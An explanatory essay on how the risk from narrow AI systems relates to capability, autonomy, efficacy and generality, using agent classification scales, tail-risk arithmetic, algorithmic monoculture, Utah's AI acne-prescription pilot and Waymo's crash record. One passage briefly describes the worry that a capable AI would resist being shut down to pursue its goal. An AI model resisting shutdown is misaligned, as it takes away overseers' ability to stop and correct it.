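# Narrow AI systems and how their risk grows with intelligence and autonomy

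## What do narrow, intelligent and autonomous mean, and what is the claim about risk?

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as driving a car or turning speech into text, and cannot apply that skill to other work. Some narrow systems can injure or kill people when they go wrong. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that aims to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, says in its introductory web page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that this risk is "present even with narrow AI" and "grows as levels of AI intelligence and autonomy increase".

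The sentence refers to the risk from autonomous weapons. It closes a paragraph about machines programmed to kill, in which the Institute argues that such weapons could cause mass casualties in the wrong hands and that an arms race could lead to a war nobody intended. Designers would also make the weapons hard for an enemy to switch off, so their own side might lose control of them. A weapon exists to do harm, so a more intelligent one is almost by definition more dangerous, although a more discriminating one might also spare more bystanders. But driving well consists largely of not hitting people, so a more intelligent driving system is not obviously more dangerous. Applying the sentence to narrow AI in general therefore requires a further argument.

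Writers now often make the claim in that wider form. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues against any AI, weapon or not, that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Anthony Aguirre, who works at the Institute, gives a more careful version in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its executive summary separates autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and places the great danger in systems that are high on all three. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre counts systems that are high on only one property as the least problematic. His examples are an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go (highly capable). He says systems that combine two of the properties have wider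 uses and carry more risk. This goes well beyond the sentence about weapons, because it adds generality and makes the danger depend on how the properties combine.

Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about a proposed principle that planning for AI risks should match their expected impact. Dan Weld, a professor at the University of Washington, endorsed the principle but thought the immediate risk was "less a function of the intelligence of the system" than of its autonomy, specifically the power of its effectors and the constraints on its behaviour. An effector is whatever a system acts with, such as a robot's arm, a car's steering or a program's authority to place orders. Weld compared AlphaGo, which has never hurt anyone and cannot, with the trading program of the firm Knight Capital, which is much less intelligent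 but lost $440 million in forty-five minutes.

Weld's comparison is limited because he picked the two systems by hand, and they differ in more than intelligence. AlphaGo also chose its moves without anyone approving them, but it had no connection to money, machinery or people. The contrast is therefore mainly evidence about effectors, the means a system has of acting on the world, and only weak evidence about autonomy in the ordinary sense of acting unsupervised. It also doesn't settle whether intelligence matters. A skilled system with no means of acting does no harm, but skill could still add to the risk once the system has those means. Weld was speaking of immediate risk, and he supported having some people work on the problems of general AI.

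### The terms

General-purpose AI works across many unrelated kinds of task. Today it is usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Institute's page describes the AI of its day as narrow, which was fair then but no longer is. Capability, which the Institute and Aguirre call intelligence, is how well a system performs the tasks it attempts, whatever their range. A system can be highly capable without being general, and vice versa. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) cites a classification by Morris and colleagues that rates the two properties separately. It rates AlphaGo as narrow but "virtuoso", a class that requires the skill of the top one per cent of skilled adults. It rates the language models of around 2024 as general, but at about the level of an unskilled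 person.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, given its means of acting and where people have placed it. Weld conflated the two, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish them with two examples. One financial program recommends trades to a human client, while another executes market transactions worth millions. Both could judge the market identically, though a mistake by the second would have greater consequences.

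*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the word "agent" still has no widely accepted definition and that leading companies stress different things. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tools. Most uses of the word describe a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as code, web services or machines.

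### Average loss and tail risk

Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Where several outcomes are possible, one multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results:

average loss = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

The sum is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't show whether the losses are small and frequent or large and rare. Suppose one system causes a hundred accidents a year at $10,000 each, and another causes nothing in a normal year but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 billion loss. Both have an average loss of $1 million a year. An insurer could cover the first system's losses out of ordinary premiums, but a loss from the second might bankrupt it. Tail risk is the chance of rare losses far larger than the average loss, and nearly all of the second system's risk is of this kind.

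Two of Conn's interviewees disagreed about how to treat such cases. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, argued that even a small probability of human extinction matters enormously when multiplied by the number of people it would affect. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, worried that the formula fails for very large losses, and gave the example of a probability of 0.000001 per cent, or one in a hundred million. With about eight billion people alive, the average loss is 80 deaths, the same as for an accident certain to kill 80 people. But the extinction risk would almost certainly kill nobody, with a tiny chance of killing everybody. The two risks seem to call for different precautions, but comparing their average losses gives no reason to treat them differently.

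A risk is bounded when someone can estimate its largest plausible loss in advance from what the system can do, where it runs and how fast a person can stop it. A bounded risk may still be serious, such as the risk that a car kills its passengers. In the Institute's sentence, "grow" could refer to the average loss or to rare, extreme losses, and one can increase without the other. A better system might have fewer accidents each year but a larger worst case.

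### Levels of driving automation

The best-known scale of autonomy is for driving. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines six levels, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise. At level 0 the human does all the driving. A level 1 car has one automated function to assist the driver and a level 2 car combines several, but the driver must stay engaged throughout. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with a human ready to take control. At level 4 it needs no human intervention under those conditions, and at level 5 it drives under all conditions. The roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for make up its operating domain, which the industry calls the operational design domain. Level 4 cars have a limited operating domain and level 5 cars do not. The scale grades who is responsible for the driving and where, not how well the car drives, so a car designed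 to drive without human help in a limited domain would be at level 4 even if it drove badly.

### Four dimensions of an agent

Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, adapted the driving scale to AI agents in general and added three more scales, each running from 0 to 5.

A system at autonomy level A.0 can act only as dictated by its principal, the person or group it works for. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think A.5 is undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both limited and robustly aligned with what people want.

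The efficacy scale combines a system's power within its environment with the kind of environment it acts in. Its power may be observation only, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment may be simulated, mediated (the system affects the world only through people who act on its output) or physical. A system that only observes is rated E.0 in any environment. A constrained system in a simulation is rated E.1, and each step up in power or towards the physical world adds one level, up to E.5 for comprehensive control of a physical environment. A constrained system in the physical world and a system with comprehensive control of a simulation are therefore both rated E.3.

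At the lowest level of goal complexity (GC.1), a system pursues a single goal directly. At GC.2 it pursues one through a longer sequence of actions, at GC.3 it breaks a goal into subgoals, at GC.4 it balances and orders many of them, and at GC.5 it generates its own goals without limit. Generality also has five levels, and narrow AI covers the first two. A G.1 system can do one task and can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones, while a G.2 system can do a family of related tasks. A G.3 system can work in several domains that call on different mental abilities, a G.4 system can do most human cognitive tasks, and a G.5 system can do all of them.

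Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems:

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | G.1 | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 |
| Waymo | G.2 | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | G.3 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | G.3 | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves unaided, but people start and end the games, and its moves affect only the game. ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's chatbot, has no tools and influences the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, could also operate a browser and send instructions to other software, which is why it scores one point higher on efficacy. Waymo's driverless car drives in traffic with other people, and much of what it does there cannot be undone.

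The Waymo car scores highest of the four systems in the table on autonomy and efficacy and ties for highest on goal complexity, yet it is less general than either language model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call its G.2 generality "medium", but it covers only driving. So any limit that narrowness puts on risk does not come from keeping systems weak or closely supervised. Narrowness may even help to explain the car's autonomy, since A.4 requires independence only in certain circumstances, and a company can specify and test those circumstances more easily for one task than for a hundred.

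The numbers should be read with caution, because they are two researchers' judgements on scales with no agreed way of measuring, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the efficacy grid only as a heuristic. A bigger problem for the Institute's claim is that none of the four columns measures how well a system performs. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but its row doesn't show this. Goal complexity comes closest, because pursuing a complex goal takes some competence, but a system may pursue many subgoals badly or a single goal very well. Evidence of "intelligence", the property the Institute put first, therefore has to come from elsewhere.

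Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat efficacy as a loose proxy for the amount of harm a system could do. They argue that more autonomy calls for stronger real-time oversight, because the principal steps in less often, and that complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people wanted. They think specialised agents may cause serious trouble within their own domain but are unlikely to cause it across many sectors at once, whereas general-purpose agents may carry risks across the boundaries between systems. The two reached these expectations by reasoning and did not test them against accidents or losses.

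The scores for the language models are also old. ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and today's agents would score higher. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, each of which had to have at least intermediate autonomy, the A.3 that Claude reached. It grades them on a different five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, operated at levels 4 and 5, with little opportunity for the user to intervene midway. Business agents often operated at levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them, triggered by events such as an incoming email. The two scales do not convert exactly, but agents have clearly become more autonomous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann,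 Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that agents' autonomy rose through 2025 as companies released more of them.

Goal complexity has probably risen too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest gauging it by the length of the tasks a system can complete, and the research group METR measures something similar. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability. GPT-4, a model from 2023, has a horizon of four minutes according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critique of METR's method that uses the method's own figure. By 2026 the best horizons at 50 per cent success had passed ten hours, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), though horizons at 80 per cent success are several times shorter. The tasks come from software engineering, which suits AI unusually well because a computer can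 easily check the results, so the figures are a poor guide to how agents perform elsewhere. Still, the choice of tasks alone can't explain a rise from minutes to hours.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles when it is deployed with different tools or in different surroundings. A company can raise a system's autonomy by removing an approval step, or its efficacy by connecting it to a bank account, without making the model any more capable. Such changes make it possible, at least in principle, to separate each property's contribution to risk, which neither the Institute's sentence nor Weld's pair of examples does.

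Three questions about risk need evidence. The first is what capability adds if a system's freedom and means of acting stay the same. The second is what autonomy adds if nobody approves the system's steps but it is no more capable than before. The third is what generality adds once a system can carry its skills and mistakes outside the task its builders had in mind.

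## Why is the harm a narrow system can do usually limited?

Waymo's driverless car is a narrow system that drives unsupervised in traffic, where a mistake can kill. But one bad decision by one car can hurt only the people in or near it. Six limits keep the harm from most narrow systems small, and only some of them come from narrowness.

### The six limits

A narrow system usually has a fixed set of outputs that its builders chose in advance, and it fails by producing the wrong one. A spam filter, for example, can only fail by junking a wanted message or letting an unwanted one through. This makes the failures easy to list, though not necessarily mild, since a weapon that can only fire or hold fire can still kill.

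Many narrow systems can also act only weakly or locally. A robot vacuum cleaner can break a vase, but only in the home it is cleaning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe such minor effects as typically local, temporary and confined to a few features of the surroundings. A medical AI that only suggests diagnoses acts weakly because a physician can reject a wrong one.

Restricting where and how a system operates keeps it out of the situations where its mistakes would do the most damage. A driverless shuttle that never leaves a fenced campus or exceeds 15 miles an hour cannot cause a motorway pile-up. The restriction also makes the risk easier to estimate, because engineers can list the hazards of one campus far more completely than those of a whole country's roads.

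Narrow systems generally cannot plan outside their task. When AlphaGo searches for a way to win, it compares only sequences of legal moves. A losing Go program therefore can't distract its opponent or tamper with the clock. It may play a bad move that nobody foresaw, but the harm is limited to the game.

Narrow systems also have no tendency to resist being stopped. Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable system would resist shutdown because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. To do so, it would need some representation of its own shutdown and some way to prevent it. A photo-tagging program has neither, so it runs the same way even when an administrator is about to delete it. This limit largely follows from a narrow system's inability to plan outside its task. People can still make such a system hard to switch off, as the Future of Life Institute expects the designers of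 autonomous weapons to do.

Finally, people can usually halt a narrow system and repair it. A hospital that finds its scan-reading software missing tumours can switch it off and have radiologists read the scans. This works only if someone notices the fault, has the authority to act and has an alternative to the system. They also have to act before the losses grow large, which Knight Capital failed to do.

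### Limits inside the software and limits around it

Some of these limits are properties of the software, and others depend on the people who use it:

| Limit | Where it lies | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of outputs | Inside | A new version that can produce other things |
| Weak or local means of acting | Either | A stronger machine, or a connection to an account or device |
| Restricted operating domain | Either | New maps or settings, or permission to go further |
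| No planning outside the task | Inside | A different kind of system |
| No tendency to resist being stopped | Inside | A different kind of system |
| People who can halt and repair it | Outside | Fewer staff, less monitoring, or nothing to fall back on |

Two of the limits can come from either the system itself or the instructions of the people who run it. One shuttle may stay on its campus because its maps end at the fence, and another because its operator has told the staff not to send it any further. The two shuttles behave the same way until somebody changes the instruction, after which only the second can go beyond the fence.

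People can remove a limit outside the software without changing any code, for instance when a company drops an approval step or a regulator grants a waiver. The software would still pass the same tests, but a mistake could now do more harm. Testing the software alone therefore can't establish that a risk is bounded. People can also remove limits inside the software, but doing so produces a new version, which someone can test before releasing it.

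### Utah's acne prescriptions

A medical trial in Utah has both kinds of limit and removes some of the outside limits according to a published plan. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write new acne prescriptions under physician oversight. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients prove their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the system produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

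According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order any oral drug, including isotretinoin, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. Automated rules block or refer anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drugs. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system can select only from preapproved treatments (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

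These limits keep the harm from any one wrong prescription fairly small. The most likely results are irritated skin, an allergic reaction or a delay in treating something that is not acne. But the exclusions depend on accurate information about the patient. A face scan can't show that a patient is pregnant, so the pregnancy exclusion presumably relies on her answers.

The main outside limit is review by physicians, which decreases over three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians licensed in Utah independently review every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. The state and the company, quoted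 by ABC News, both give this monthly figure, but ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

The program's list of treatments, exclusion rules and skill can all stay the same between the 100th patient and the 101st. The system becomes more autonomous only because people supervise it less, and a wrong prescription can now reach a patient before any physician has seen it.

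To move to each new stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, which also requires that the system has missed none of its automatic exclusions. These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients can rule out only fairly common harms. If 3 per cent of patients suffered a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 100. With 500 patients, the same reasoning rules out rates above roughly 0.6 per cent. The first stage is also an easier test than it looks, because two physicians have already stopped the prescriptions they disagreed with. Its count of adverse events therefore doesn't measure how safe the system is without them, which is what matters in the next stage. The agreement rate is a more direct test of the program. Nolla says clinicians had already agreed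 with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases, which leaves up to 4 in every 100 where they did not, though some of those disagreements may have been harmless differences of preference.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the trial to twelve months and to the services in the company's proposal. The state can end the trial at any time and for any reason. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and full physician review resumes immediately after such an event. The company also cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, which gives it a financial reason to find faults early.

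The parties can amend the proposal if they all sign a written change. Utah has already revised its agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The revision removed two drugs from the permitted list. It also allows physician review to be reduced only after 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total. Both changes made the limits stricter, but the parties could loosen them the same way.

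The trial exists only because Utah waived an older limit, the rule that a licensed human must prescribe. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah agrees that its waivers don't cover federal law, so her question remains open.

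### One flaw in many copies

The limits on Nolla's system apply to each prescription, but they don't cap how many can be wrong at once. Every patient uses the same program, so if an update made it misread scans from a popular phone, everyone with that phone could get the wrong cream. Sampling is more likely to catch a fault like this than an isolated mistake. With a 10 per cent sample, a single wrong prescription has a 1 in 10 chance of review, but if there are 22 in a month, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 90 per cent. The physician still has to recognise the error, and up to a month may have passed by then.

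Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event makes several components fail together. It particularly interests them because it defeats backups. Suppose a power station has two pumps and needs only one, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when called on. If the failures are independent, the station loses both pumps 1 time in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded room or the same botched maintenance, the station loses both about 1 time in 900. Adding a third identical pump in the same room improves this only to about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if the failures were independent. Engineers therefore prefer backups of a different design in a different place. Similarly, if Nolla's two physicians both see the program's recommendation before making up their minds, it may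 sway them in the same direction.

An invented fleet shows how much a shared flaw can matter when there are thousands of copies. A company runs 4,000 driverless cars, which have 2 serious crashes a year between them on average. To begin with, assume that the crashes are independent. The Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k crashes in a year when the average is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

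Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). With λ = 2, the chance of a year with no crashes is about 13.5 per cent. The chance of 10 or more crashes is 1 minus the sum of the chances for 0 to 9 crashes. That comes to 0.0000465, or about 1 in 21,500.

Now add a 1 per cent chance each year of a shared flaw, perhaps from a software update, that makes 1 per cent of the cars crash before the company stops the fleet. That would be 40 crashes. The average hardly moves:

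2 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.4 crashes a year

But a year with the flaw is certain to have more than 10 crashes, so the chance of such a year becomes:

0.99 × 0.0000465 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01005

This is about 1 in 100, or 216 times as likely as before. Two further cases help to show where the increase comes from:

| Fleet | Average crashes a year | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent crashes only | 2.0 | 1 in 21,500 |
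| More crashes, all still independent | 2.4 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Shared flaw, fleet stopped after 40 crashes | 2.4 | 1 in 100 |
| Shared flaw, fleet stopped after 4 crashes | 2.04 | 1 in 4,700 |

The second and third fleets have the same average, but the third is about fifty times more likely to have a very bad year. The fourth fleet is just as likely to have the flaw, but the company stops the cars ten times sooner, which removes nearly all of the extra risk of a very bad year.

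These figures are made up, and a real flaw might be rarer. But even a flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing up each year would make a year of 10 or more crashes about three times as likely, while adding only 0.004 crashes to the yearly average. A company would also struggle to detect the danger from its own record. If the flaw has a 1 per cent chance of showing up each year, a fleet has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without seeing it, and its record would look just like that of a fleet without the flaw.

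Shared software also lets the company correct a fault in every car at once, as Waymo has done in its recalls. Human drivers don't learn from each other's crashes this way. Whether sharing software helps or hurts overall depends largely on how many crashes happen before the company finds the fault.

The total risk in this example is still bounded. The largest plausible loss is roughly the number of cars, times the share that fail before someone stops them, times the loss from each failure. Narrowness mainly limits the loss from each failure. The company decides how many cars to run, and its monitoring determines how quickly it stops them. If it expanded to 40,000 cars and changed nothing else, the same flaw would cause 400 crashes, although each car would be as narrow and as skilled as before. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale gives a car the same score whether the fleet has 40 cars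 or 40,000, though they acknowledge that it might need extra dimensions for the speed and scale of an agent's effects.

### Many users of one algorithm

The copies can belong to different organisations. When many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm, or with algorithms built from the same parts, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after farms that all grow one variety of a crop and can lose everything to one disease. One reason it happens, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations have the resources to build their own systems, so many end up using the same ones. Its examples include federal agencies that screen job applications through the same service.

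A monoculture can make the worst outcome far more common even as it lowers the average error. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants, independently. A qualified person who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If the employers switch to a shared program that wrongly rejects only 8 per cent, each makes fewer mistakes, but the same 8 per cent of qualified applicants are rejected by all five.

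There is some evidence that real algorithms behave this way. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) used standard algorithmic fairness datasets to test whether systems with shared components give bad outcomes to the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many uses, and depended considerably on how developers had adapted it. The tests used benchmarks, so they don't measure how many people actual employers or lenders shut out.

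Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when it is more accurate than what each member used before. This can happen without a rare flaw or any other unexpected event.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and a program that both firms can buy does so 68 per cent of the time. When a recruiter or the program does not rank her first, an ordinary applicant is on top and the order is otherwise random.

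If both firms buy the program, the first hires her 68 per cent of the time. When it misses her, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which is hers half the time. The chance that somebody hires her is:

0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84

If both firms keep their own recruiters, the first hires her only 60 per cent of the time. But the second firm's recruiter judges the applicants afresh, and ranks her above the one remaining ordinary applicant 70 per cent of the time:

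0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88

The more accurate program therefore leaves her without a job more often, because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake when it might have corrected it. Neither firm has a reason to return to its own recruiter. When both use the program, each hires her 42 per cent of the time. If one firm went back to its recruiter while its rival kept the program, it would hire her about 41 per cent of the time.

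How far this counts against sharing depends on how good the shared algorithm is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning monoculture because of a quick comparison with farming. It finds that several algorithms provide better information than a single shared one if the shared one is only about as good as each of them. A much better shared algorithm can make up for the lost variety. In the hiring example, this happens once the program ranks the excellent applicant first more than 76 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies to safety, so a car company should not give half its fleet a much worse driving program just so that the two halves fail at different times.

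Organisations could in principle sometimes use different models without losing accuracy, though. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that, for many tasks, numerous models are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Organisations may not choose different models unprompted, since buying the common product is cheaper. AI systems may not diverge by themselves either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules of a game rewarded them for differing, whereas human players varied theirs.

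The same paper examines a freight market in which AI agents act for the shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to the agents' choices. At first the agents agreed with each other as strongly as earlier research would predict. How long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on which models the agents ran. In a market like this, a carrier that everyone picks can run out of trucks or raise its prices, so some shippers go elsewhere. A fault in a fleet's driving software has no such automatic check, so the number of crashes depends on how soon someone notices the pattern and stops the cars.

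## What does the record of driverless cars show?

American companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Few other narrow systems that can kill people have a public record like this. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. The company has also had to recall its whole fleet several times, and twice the fault came back after it had sent out a repair.

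### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its safety data online. The latest release covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

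| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over the whole distance, the first row amounts to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. A count this small could differ by chance, but the top of its usual 95 per cent range is just under nine, which would still be 85 per cent below the benchmark. The count could also be slightly too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

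The injury figures are based on many more crashes. Waymo had about 180, compared with an expected 1,020 or so. These include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact with something, whoever was at fault. The improvement is greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Many of these are presumably human drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind, which better software in the Waymo can only partly prevent.

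### How the human benchmark works

The comparison depends on the human crash rate as much as on Waymo's. To estimate the human rate, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road the comparison covers, which exclude freeways, and then make three adjustments.

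The human crash rate is based on the number of crashed vehicles, not the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo counts a crash whenever one of its cars is in one, so the human rate has to be counted per vehicle too. Using one crash per 200 miles as the human rate would make an equally safe Waymo car look twice as dangerous.

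The researchers also raise the human injury-crash rate to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32 per cent of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74 per cent. The researchers make no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so those comparisons probably understate how often human drivers have them.

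Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Busy central streets, where a taxi service spends much of its time, have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. This weighting matters a great deal for the results in individual cities. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmarks differ.

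Some differences remain. The mileage data don't show the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. None of the cities has much snow. A Waymo car often travels empty between passengers, so there may be nobody inside to hurt, but that can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, since the airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver who is watching the road. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so there is no crash rate for them to compare with Waymo's. Waymo does cite an insurance study over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. The study found that Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than recent car models driven by people.

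Waymo says it has driven too few miles on freeways for a useful comparison, so its safety figures cover only surface streets. They don't show how safely the cars drive past a road crew at 65 miles an hour.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It uses crashes from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, where the cars covered about 50 million driverless miles and human drivers covered about 222 billion miles.

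The researchers had to clean the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA before counting crashes. Hundreds were duplicates. Others described cars with the automation switched off, cars on private land or events that weren't really crashes. Until a rule change in 2025, a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. The cleaning left 736 crashes. The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A deployed airbag made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene did not. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver.

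By that comparison, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Its overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, but Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024 and the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. That figure doesn't cover all crashes, but it suggests that the early Austin result was mostly due to chance.

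The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and others might have judged differently. But human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded well over a hundred Waymo crashes.

The injury results of the two studies are almost identical, at 81 and 82 per cent. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both studies rely on crashes Waymo reported and miles Waymo counted. The IIHS study is an independent check on the method, but only partly on the data.

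IIHS complains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, or whether a human was at the wheel for those miles. Waymo is alone among its competitors in volunteering its mileage. The study found 50 reportable crashes of cars run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and 10 of cars run by Zoox, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether their crash rates are high or low. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

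### Deaths, and whether to wait

Neither study shows that driverless cars kill fewer people. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would produce only a few deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference. It includes deaths in its figures for serious injuries but doesn't report them separately. Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. A comparison that ignores fault would count both crashes against Waymo, and because so few deaths are expected, two or three such crashes could completely change the result.

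Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers with consumer, health and safety groups, thinks that driverless cars need rules even if their average safety record is good. In principles it published with allied organisations in 2020, it asked for federal minimum standards, including compulsory reporting of safety data and a kind of vision test in which a car has to show that it can detect and respond to other road users. It also opposed wide exemptions from existing vehicle standards.

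Waymo replies to such critics that it already assesses every new version before release. It lists the possible hazards, decides what result is acceptable for each and collects the evidence in a document called a safety case. It also cites the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found through modelling that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

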